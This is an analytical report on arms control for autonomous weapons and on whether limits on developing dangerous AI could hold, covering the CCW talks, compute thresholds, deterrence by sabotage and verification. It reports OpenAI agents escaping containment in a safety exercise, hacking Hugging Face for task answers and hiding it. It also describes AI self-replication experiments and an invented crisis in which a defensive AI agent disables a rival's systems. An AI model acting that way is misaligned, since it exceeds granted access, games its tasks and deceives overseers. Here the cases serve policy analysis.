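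Under a definition based on capability, a drone that can only follow the tank its operator picked is not autonomous. A software update that let it pick the tank itself would make it autonomous without changing how it looks from outside. The ban on blinding lasers instead defined the weapon by its purpose. A capability test is harder to evade by claiming an innocent purpose, but it also covers the warship guns that shoot down incoming missiles, which no navy intends to give up. Any rule based on capability therefore has to allow some of the weapons that the definition covers.

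### Prohibit some, regulate the rest

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users cannot predict and limit. For all others, it would restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and require human supervision.

ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives several reasons for banning autonomous weapons that target people. The law protects soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which these weapons would not pose a significant risk of attacking them. Police forces might also adopt the weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort. Armed groups might acquire or modify the weapons as well.

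The ICRC would also limit the permitted weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A tank is military regardless of who is in it, but a civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops, and a machine might strike it after the troops have left and the passengers have returned.

The place where drones are used matters as much as their software. Suppose, using invented numbers, that drones recognise 95 per cent of tanks and mistake 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for tanks. In a desert area with 10 tanks and 20 civilian vehicles, they would attack 9.5 tanks and 0.2 civilian vehicles on average, so about 2 per cent of their strikes would hit civilians. On the edge of a town with 10 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles, they would attack 10 civilian vehicles on average, and more than half of their strikes would hit civilians. A time limit matters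 for a similar reason, because the tanks may drive away and ordinary traffic may return.

### What did Geneva decide in November 2026?

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which also includes the ban on blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. On 4 September 2026 the experts adopted a set of "elements" for a future instrument, without saying whether that instrument should be binding.

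States reached agreement partly by leaving things out. The December 2025 working draft had included a provision against making, buying or storing autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that the chair dropped a paragraph covering manufacturing. He explained that some governments thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. According to the ICRC, the draft also lacked a ban on targeting people and a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, both of which the ICRC wanted to add.

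The group's report went to a preparatory meeting the following week. The machine-made transcript, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records Austria complaining that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, and Panama regretting the loss of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control. Turkey had already stated for the record that, in its view, the text created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control of a weapon.

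The review conference ran from 16 to 21 November. Supporters of a treaty wanted a mandate to negotiate one. Some countries objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. Governments will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, JURIST reports.

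The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had used a stricter standard, listing over 70 states as ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, and Russian objections over procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, but in den Bosch had told Reuters, ThePrint's source, that this deadline would realistically be missed.

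#### The case for and against new law

Russia argues that the laws of war already apply in full to weapons that use AI, and that nobody has made a convincing case for further bans. It accepts that people should control these weapons but wants each state to choose how. It also thinks autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians, presumably by hitting targets more accurately. The United States prefers voluntary norms. At the September meeting, its delegate wanted the experts to spend more time on how existing rules apply and proposed that states tell each other about their practice. India warned against stigmatising new technology and pointed out that countries face different threats.

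Supporters of a treaty reply that lawmakers wrote the existing rules for human decisions. Those rules place duties on states and individuals, and it may be unclear who has broken them when a program chooses the wrong target. Austria fears that without a treaty, each country will interpret the rules in its own way. In August, Guterres and the ICRC's president argued for urgency in a joint appeal, warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

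Existing law already prohibits using a drone in a town if it cannot tell a tank from a bus, as Russia says. But the law does not settle when a person must make the decision to attack, and the December draft does little to settle it either. Much of the draft restates duties that states already have, so making it binding would change less than the argument over its legal form suggests. The content that experts put into it in 2027 and 2028 matters more.

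Some observers and former military officials want states to consider a process outside the CCW. The landmine ban came about that way, and a willing majority could write stricter rules without waiting for Russia. South Africa wants a treaty but cautioned in September against moving the talks, because the CCW includes the countries that have the technology. A treaty without them would bind mainly states that were not going to build the weapons. Members that border a hostile non-member might also leave later, as five states did with the landmine ban.

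### Jamming in Ukraine

A pilot flies a typical small attack drone in Ukraine by watching video from its camera. Both armies jam the radio signals that carry the video and the pilot's commands, and the signals also tend to fail as the drone drops towards the ground. If the drone has terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen, and software steers the drone for the last few hundred metres even if the signal is lost.

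In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimated that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs about 6.7 drones per hit without autonomous navigation and 1.3 with it. If an ordinary drone cost $500 and autonomous navigation added $100, each hit would cost about $3,300 without it and $800 with it. The estimate may be optimistic because it draws on people who build and use these systems, but an army would find even half the improvement hard to refuse.

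Guided drones still made up a small share of the total in 2024 and 2025. Bondar estimated that Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, out of nearly two million drones of all kinds. In July 2025 the company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year. That was enough for fewer than one in a hundred of the roughly 4.5 million small attack drones Ukraine planned to buy that year, though other firms also made kits. These figures describe purchases or plans and do not show how many attacks ended without a pilot. The share of guided drones may also have grown a good deal since.

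Most of this belongs in the second row of the table, where a person picks the target. There is less evidence of drones that search for and select targets on their own. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that it said could do both. Ukraine has an interest in making Russian weapons sound alarming, but its engineers had examined captured V2Us.

Armies can also beat jamming without handing decisions to software. Both sides fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries the video and commands and cannot be jammed. The pilot stays in control until impact. But the spool adds weight, the fibre can snag or break, and its length limits the drone's range, so armies would still lose some capability under a rule that left them with only this option.

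Like the submarine rules, a requirement that a person approve every strike lets the enemy exploit the side that obeys it. Armed merchant ships made it dangerous for submarines to surface, and a cheap jammer makes it pointless to wait for approval because it blocks the signal. The better the enemy's jamming becomes, the more an army gains by dropping the rule.

### What happened in Libya?

In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported on fighting in Libya the year before. Forces of the government in Tripoli had pursued General Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops with armed drones and with autonomous weapons "such as" the Kargu-2, a small exploding drone made by the Turkish company STM. The panel wrote that these weapons could attack without a data link to their operator, which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". Newspapers around the world reported that a robot had probably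 killed people on its own for the first time.

The panel had not established that. Its report described what the drones could do, but did not say whether any Kargu-2 had selected its own target or killed anybody in that battle. STM had advertised autonomous attacks, but its chief executive later said that the drone could not strike until an operator pressed a button. Both statements could be true of the same drone in different modes.

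Investigators could identify a Kargu-2 drone from its wreckage, but they couldn't tell whether it was operating autonomously when it dived. Only the operator or the operator's records could show that, and an army accused of breaking a rule has little reason to share those records. Gas, by contrast, leaves a residue that laboratories can identify, as they did with samples from Illinka in Ukraine.

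### Which line would be easiest to keep?

The main proposals do quite differently on the six tests.

| Test | Meaningful human control | No machines that target people | No unpredictable systems | Limits by place and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear in kind | No | Mostly | No | Yes, if the boundary is public and conspicuous |
| Cheap enough to keep | Not under jamming, if it means approving each strike | Less so where drones hunt infantry | Yes | Mostly |
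| Backed by reciprocity | Weakly, since breaches are hard to prove | Yes, if soldiers can recognise a breach | Little, and it needs little | Yes |
| Practicable | Depends on the definition | Yes, by design | Hard to test | Mostly, though jamming can mislead a drone about its position |
| Visible when crossed | No | Partly, from captured drones | Only after a failure | Partly, from where strikes land |
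| Repairable after an accident | Sometimes | Sometimes | Hard if every copy has the fault | Often, for a single stray |

A requirement for meaningful human control has the same weakness as a rule allowing "some gas". Every government can accept it because each can draw the line where it likes, but once an army has moved past the strictest version, no other stopping point stands out. The main fault of the limit on bombing cities was that victims could not tell what the attacker had aimed at. Similarly, a soldier under attack from a drone today can't tell whether a pilot or a program chose him, and will probably assume it was a program.

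A ban on machines that target people is easier to state. The ICRC's proposed wording covers weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", which closely follows the definition of a mine in the landmine ban. A weapon triggered by a tank would fall outside this wording, even though there are people inside the tank. The difficulty is that armies would have to give up a useful weapon. Small drones in Ukraine spend much of their time hunting individual soldiers, and an army short of men may want machines that can do this without pilots.

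This line would also be easier to check than most limits on software because a drone, unlike a program in a data centre, often comes down on the enemy's side of the front, where engineers can take it apart. Software that could recognise tanks but not people would be some evidence of restraint. This would never amount to proper verification, since a government could encrypt the software, have it erase itself, or install a different version the next week. But examining captured drones needs no inspectors, so it avoids Coe and Vaynman's problem of letting the enemy into a secret base.

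Few armies would object to a ban on unpredictable weapons, since a drone that might attack its own side is no use to them. They already try to avoid such weapons, so a ban would change little. The ban would also set no threshold for how much unpredictability is too much, and outsiders would not notice a breach until something had gone wrong.

Limits by place most resemble the restraints that have held between enemies. "No autonomous attacks in towns" or "only at sea" would use boundaries that both sides can see on a map, like the Yalu. Japan's conduct with gas suggests that a weapon can be used in one area and kept out of another. The experts' draft of December 2025 asked states to keep these weapons within "a defined perimeter", but each army would define its own and need not tell the enemy. Such a rule may protect civilians, though it gives an opponent nothing to recognise or copy. Limits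 on time are also harder to uphold because they are limits of degree, and the side under attack does not know when a drone took off.

#### The example of landmines

Supporters of a treaty can answer that complicated definitions have worked before. The landmine ban covers mines that a person sets off but exempts those meant for vehicles, including some rigged to explode if anyone tampers with them. Lawyers argued for years over that exemption, yet treaty members destroyed more than 50 million mines. A definition can work despite some unclear cases if most of the weapons plainly fall on one side of it.

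This is a fair reply to the complaint that nobody can define autonomy, and the experts' agreement in September strengthens it. It is a weaker reply to the objection that compliance is hard to verify. Officials can count mines in a warehouse and blow them up in front of witnesses, but an army that removed autonomous targeting from its drones could put it back overnight.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

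Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, has drawn some of the firmest lines in this area. It had a contract with the US Department of Defense and wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets with no person involved. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that current models were not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, but that such weapons might one day be important for national defence.

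The department insisted on the right to use the model for all lawful purposes. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic feared, so the dispute was about who had the authority to forbid them. An elected government has a good case that a supplier should not decide how it fights. Anthropic argued that it could put little trust in a promise the department refused to write into the contract.

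When Anthropic held out, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk under two different laws. The label was designed for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage American systems. Anthropic sued, and in August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

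The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This is a problem for any supplier with a red line. Being able to switch off or alter its model gives the supplier a way to enforce the limit, but on this view it also makes the supplier dangerous to buy from. Without that ability, the supplier has to trust the customer to respect the limit.

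Rival suppliers accepted broader terms. Elon Musk's company xAI agreed to all lawful uses. OpenAI's chief executive had told his staff that he would draw the same lines as Anthropic. Within hours of the breakdown, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and said the deal ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. But the contract language it published barred the models from independently directing such weapons only where law, regulation or the department's policy required human control. The Pentagon writes that policy and has never banned autonomous weapons, so it could loosen the limit without breaking the contract.

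Anthropic therefore lost a customer by refusing, but did little to restrict the American armed forces, which could use other models. The refusal might have restricted them more if every leading supplier had insisted on the same two terms. Even then, the limit would not have depended on reciprocity between enemies, because it would have bound the United States but not Russia or China.

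## Could limits on developing dangerous AI hold?

A ban on building self-improving AI or superintelligence probably could not hold in the forms its supporters have proposed, because nobody has found the line between permitted and forbidden research. A limit on the computing power used to train a model is more likely to hold, since inspectors can count chips. But it would restrain developers less each year as they learned to do more with the same computers. The temptation to break either kind of limit depends on what governments think the winner of an AI race would get.

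### What would count as crossing?

The Global Call's example on self-replication forbids developing systems "capable of replicating" themselves without human authorisation. On a literal reading, developers crossed this line some time ago. In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University reported, in *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*, that two freely available models had made working copies of themselves, one in 50 per cent of trials and the other in 90 per cent. The researchers had given the models tools and access to their own files, so the result is little evidence of whether a model could escape. To escape, a model would also have to pay for computers elsewhere and keep running while people tried to shut it down. It could be good at some of these steps and bad at others, so the ability to escape is a matter of degree.

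A rule against systems actually copying themselves onto computers outside their developer's control would be much clearer. Either the developer or the owner of the other computers might notice a breach. In a similar case involving hacking, more than a thousand OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped containment during a safety exercise, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They broke into the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing.

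The campaign's wording on self-improvement again makes human authorisation the test. AI companies use their models to write code and run experiments for the next model, and people at those companies authorise the work. A company could automate nearly all its research without crossing the line, as long as somebody approved it. Only the company's records would show what that person had approved, and even those might not show whether the person had understood it.

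The most developed definition of superintelligence comes from a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition doesn't settle how many domains make a broad range, so it is unclear whether it covers a system that beats experts at mathematics and programming but fails at tasks most people find easy. It also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, an ability nobody could test fully without risking that outcome.

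The bill tries to draw an earlier line by banning systems with any of six "precursor" traits. One is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article against the bill, points out that the bill's sponsors had said current models can automate such research. If they are right, the bill would outlaw systems already in use. An early line leaves room for mistakes in measuring how close a system is to the real danger. But it also makes compliance much more expensive, and companies would have to give up products they already sell.

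### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how hard it is for a developer to tell when it has crossed a line. Its safety policy includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects its models to improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the speedup, rather than growth in computing power or other resources.

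In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used one of the report's main indicators to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

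*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR made its own estimate after examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewing about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated rate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

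In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had done so. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the company had already crossed the threshold based on observed progress.

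The range of 1.1 to 2.9 is too wide to show whether she is right. METR had far more access than a foreign government could expect, yet it could not tell which side of the line the company was on. A rival government relying on spies and satellites would know less and probably assume the worst.

The choice of measure also affects when a company appears to cross a threshold. Cotra reasons that models improve through better methods and more computing power. For better methods alone to double the overall pace, developers must find them perhaps two to three times as fast, which takes both researchers' work and computers for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, researchers' work must increase by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. She thinks the figure may now be about ten times, because the easiest ideas are found first. These numbers are rough, but if the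 reasoning is right, a threshold based on overall progress gives a much later warning than one set at a doubling of researchers' output.

### A limit on computing power

Developers can estimate in advance how many arithmetic operations it will take to train a large model. Some laws already use this count to decide which developers must follow extra rules. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a California law of 2025 uses 10²⁶. Neither law forbids training above its threshold. In 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, drafted an international agreement that would ban training above 10²⁴ operations.

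Any compute threshold is arbitrary, since a model doesn't change in any particular way at 10²⁵ operations. Schelling's theory suggests that rivals would not settle on one tacitly, especially when three different powers of ten are already in use. A treaty could still make one number conspicuous, as New START did with 1,550 warheads. Developers could then tell before starting a training run whether it would exceed the limit, which they can't do with a limit on capability.

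Better algorithms weaken a limit on computing power over time. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, roughly what Nvidia's H100 manages in training, a run of 10²⁵ operations needs about 2,900 chips for 100 days, enough to fill a sizeable data centre. If efficiency keeps improving at the same rate, getting the same result in the same time will take about 360 chips after two years and 45 after four, few enough to fit in an ordinary server room.

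Governments would therefore have to halve the limit every eight months to keep the same models out of reach, and each reduction would forbid smaller runs that had been legal and were harder to detect. A limit would probably slow algorithmic progress somewhat, because researchers test many ideas in large experiments. But Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects that even a limit below the size of current training runs would not stop progress, because better methods and training data would continue to improve models. A limit on training also leaves developers free to use more computing power to run a finished model, which can improve its answers.

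The four lines have different weaknesses.

| Test | No self-copying | No self-improvement without approval | No superintelligence | No training above a set amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear in kind | Yes for the act, no for the ability | No | No | No, but the number is exact |
| Cheap enough to keep | Mostly | Less and less | Only if governments fear it more than they want it | Not for the leading developers |
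| Backed by reciprocity | Little, and it needs little | Only if rivals notice in time | Not if the first breach is decisive | Yes, while rivals can still catch up |
| Practicable | Yes, with good containment | Hard to separate from ordinary research | Hard to test | Yes |
| Visible when crossed | If a copy turns up elsewhere | No | Perhaps too late | Partly |
| Repairable after an accident | If people can find every copy | Early on | Probably not | Yes, by stopping the run |

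### What if breaking first wins the race?

In the repeated game, restraint requires a discount factor d of at least (T − R)/(T − P). With the original payoffs of T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, that minimum was 0.5. If a lead in AI raises T to 10, the minimum becomes 7/9, or about 0.78. If rivals also need four rounds to notice a violation, it rises to 0.94.

Rivals may also fail to notice at all. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, works out the condition when each breach has a chance ψ of raising an alarm, after which everyone abandons the limit. In the notation used here, it is

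(1 − d)(T − R) ≤ dψ(R − P).

The left side is what a government gains from one breach, and the right side is what it can expect to lose afterwards.

| Chance of noticing a breach | Lowest d if a breach brings 5 | Lowest d if a breach brings 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| 20% | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.97 |

Dasdan's condition assumes there are no false alarms, which is optimistic for AI. If the true value could be 1.1 when METR estimates 2, a rival could easily accuse a developer of exceeding the limit when it hadn't.

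More seriously, all these figures depend on the game continuing after a breach. If the first breach brings a lasting monopoly, no discount factor is high enough to sustain restraint, and detecting the breach doesn't help once the lead is decisive.

A breach doesn't have to be certain of success to have this effect. Let w be the chance that it ends the contest in the breaker's favour. Otherwise the rivals answer it and everyone gets 1 from then on. Even a perfectly patient government, which cares only about its average payoff in the long run, will keep the limit only if

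3 ≥ 10w + 1(1 − w),

so w can be at most 2/9, or about 22 per cent. Much of the disagreement about AI agreements comes down to this number. Someone who thinks that rivals would soon copy any breakthrough will put w near zero and see an ordinary arms control problem. Someone who expects self-improving AI to leave rivals permanently behind will put it much higher.

The payoffs could also be wrong in the other direction. A government that breaks the limit might lose control of what it builds. Suppose a breach is certain to be decisive, but with probability p the result is a disaster worth −60 a round instead of a victory worth 10. Restraint, at 3 a round, is then at least as good when

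3 ≥ 10(1 − p) − 60p,

which means that p is at least 10 per cent. A government that believed this would keep the limit for its own sake if it expected others to do the same, much as leaders keep control of nuclear launch. But it would need confidence that its rivals also saw the danger. If it expected a less cautious rival to build the system anyway, it might decide to get there first.

### Deterrence by sabotage

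Punishing a breach more harshly can lower the required patience. With T = 10, if discovery left the breaker with −4 a round instead of 1, the lowest d would fall from 0.78 back to 0.5. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a punishment of this kind, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI. Under MAIM, if one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They could begin with spying and covert interference in training, move to open cyberattacks on data centres and power supplies, and finally bomb the data centres.

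*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives MAIM as a prominent example of arms control for military AI. MAIM is closer to tacit bargaining, since it needs no treaty. Each state would hold back because it expected its own attempt at an AI monopoly to fail. The threat to attack a data centre is also easier to believe than a threat of all-out war, because a state that feared a rival's monopoly would have a strong reason to carry it out.

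In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected that rivals may not see the crucial step. They can watch chips, electricity and construction, but an important advance might be a better algorithm that leaves no trace outside the laboratory. A state could also misread an ordinary project and attack it, which is just as dangerous. Supporters answer that deterrence has never required perfect information. Large AI projects employ many people and depend on networks that foreign intelligence services can enter, so a government planning a secret bid could not count on hiding it.

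The game gives a rough idea of how good that intelligence would have to be. If an undisturbed breach would certainly win, then to bring w down to 22 per cent, rivals would have to find and stop at least 78 per cent of attempted breaches. Spies might manage that against a project with thousands of staff and a gigawatt of power, but a small team with a new algorithm would be much harder to find.

Critics also ask what would trigger the sabotage. Waiting until superintelligence would probably be too late, while an early trigger would put ordinary commercial research at risk of attack. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), favour focusing on AI research that runs with little or no human involvement. They think deterrence can survive some uncertainty about the exact trigger. That is partly true, since nuclear powers have deterred each other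 without saying exactly what would start a war. But the move to automated research is gradual, and Anthropic's case suggests that a government could cross the threshold without believing it had.

Sabotage might also only delay a project, because developers save copies of a model during training and can restart from one after an attack. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) argues that the attack pushed Iraq into a more determined and secret nuclear weapons programme. A data centre in the United States or China would be a far more dangerous target, because both countries could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

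### Could inspectors check compliance?

Inspectors could check a limit on computing power more easily than a limit on capability. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the strongest widely used systems for verifying nuclear agreements have had no known major failures, though a completely successful violation would not be in the record. Under weaker earlier systems, international inspectors concentrated on the nuclear sites that governments declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb while under inspection.

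The equivalent mistake for AI would be to watch only declared data centres. Baker outlines a system in which inspectors would also look for chips diverted to secret sites and for tampering with chips at known ones. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a method for checking how developers had used their chips. The chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model in training. The developer would later hand over a record of the training run, and inspectors would repeat parts of the run to see whether the fingerprints matched.

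Inspectors might be able to confirm the size of a training run without learning the company's methods, which could ease the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. Baker thinks that, with preparation, the main obstacles would be no worse than those governments overcame in nuclear arms control. He recommends developing the inspection methods first and starting with a limited system that governments can expand quickly. However, his argument covers only training that needs thousands of specialised chips, and better algorithms will let smaller sites train more dangerous models.

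Even perfect checks on chips would not show whether a model was dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors relied on physical measurements, which independent experts could compare with objective standards. No similar method detects harmful behaviour in AI systems before it happens. Researchers are learning to interpret models' inner workings, but their findings are not yet conclusive enough for experts in rival countries to accept as proof.

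### How would a state leave?

Governments may refuse to join an agreement if they can't see a way out, especially when their view of the risks could change within months. Finke examines this problem for a hypothetical agreement between the NATO countries and China to limit AI training, and surveys earlier treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment. None of these treaties set conditions for ending once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mainly covered members that wanted to leave early.

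An agreement with a fixed end date is easy to verify, but developers who expected the limit to lapse could spend the last months preparing to race. The repeated game has the same weakness. If both sides know which round is the last, neither has anything to lose by breaking the limit in that round. Each then has a reason to break it in the round before, and so on back to the start. A council of experts could instead decide when development had become safe, but governments might not accept its judgement, and companies would lobby it.

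Finke recommends a compromise in which the limit would last for a fixed period while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing it. Members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, compared with six months under the landmine ban. He bases the four months on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that members could stay ahead of an outsider that had just acquired enough chips.

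A four-month notice period may work better against a threat from outside the agreement than against one from another member. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A member that gave notice after secretly preparing its data centres and methods could close much of that gap before the others had restarted their work. A longer notice period would give the others more time, but it would also tempt a worried government to cheat instead of leaving openly. In Finke's scenario, the members have no technical means of halting each other's AI development, and the main penalty for cheating is a damaged reputation. He mentions proposals under which each member would hold a digital key to the others' AI computers and could stop their work by withholding it.

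### Promises, a bill and a declaration

AI companies have made their promises to pause more conditional. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. OpenAI still says in its framework that it will "halt further development" of a model with critical cyberattack abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. But since April 2025, the framework has also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. This provision resembles the reservations to the Geneva Protocol, except that no treaty binds the rival.

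In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing, according to Time, that pausing alone would help nobody if less careful developers carried on. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the whole industry to slow down. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's October filing to mean that it won't slow down by itself and expects to lose to its rivals unless it develops self-improving AI. If that is the company's view, it has an unusually direct interest in crossing one of the red lines that scientists proposed in 2024.

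A law could apply the same limit to every American company. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency wrote safety rules. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the bill's sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, though that might be too late. The bill had not become law by early December. Casar told an interviewer in November that a "skinny bill" against self-improving AI would be a priority in the next Congress and might win some Republican votes.

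An American ban would do nothing by itself to stop China. The bill's sponsors want the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere. If those efforts failed, the United States would be observing a limit that China did not, and Morrow found such one-sided restraint to be rare even in war.

The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 sets no limit on AI development. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that its signatories promise outside testing only "where appropriate" and that it sets no deadlines. The two leading countries in AI, the United States and China, did not sign, and neither did Google and Meta, two of the largest American developers, so even a strict text would not have covered them.

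## How could states keep an AI accident from ending a restraint?

Governments would have to make most of the arrangements before an accident. Restraints have survived mistakes when somebody found out what had happened and explained it believably within days. An AI system could disrupt a rival's forces in seconds, and its own government might be slow to notice. Each side would need to know in advance whom to contact, who is responsible for the system, and how long the other will wait before it strikes back.

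### Ten minutes in an invented crisis

Suppose two nuclear powers, A and B, are in a standoff at sea. A's navy uses an AI agent to defend its networks and lets it disable any computer that an intruder is using. The agent detects an intrusion and wrongly traces it to a relay station that carries messages between B's headquarters and fleet.

| Minute | In A | In B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent shuts down the relay, and nobody notices | A link to the fleet fails, perhaps because of a fault |
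| 2 | Copies of the agent at other bases shut down more relays | Several links fail at once, including one that carries missile warnings |
| 3 | Some of A's own computers stop working | Defensive software starts disabling the computers behind the attack |
| 5 | Officers report an attack by B | Officers report an attack by A |
| 10 | An engineer begins to suspect the agent | The commander must decide whether to strike before more links fail |
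| 60 | Engineers confirm the mistake | |

In this scenario, each government has real evidence within ten minutes that the other has attacked it. AsiaOne reports that in September 2026 American and Chinese security experts told their governments to prepare for cases like this, in which one side might have minutes to decide whether the other had attacked deliberately. Software can already attack an outsider's computers without being ordered to, as OpenAI agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise.

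### What is different from a stray missile?

Pakistan had tracked India's stray missile on radar and could see that it had not exploded. In the invented case, B has to work out whose software shut down the relays, whether that software was following its instructions, and whether A's leaders had approved those instructions. A third country could have routed an attack through A's computers. A's leaders know they ordered nothing, but they can't prove it, and for the first hour they can't explain what happened.

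The number of incidents also becomes a poor guide to intent. The twelve bombers over London in August 1940 were few enough to suggest an error. Suppose that the agent at any one base has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making this mistake on a given night. If the agents fail independently, the chance that two particular bases fail together is one in a million, and B would be right to suspect a plan. If they all share the same fault, the chance that every base fails together is close to 1 in 1,000. B doesn't know which is true, so it may interpret a single shared fault as a coordinated attack.

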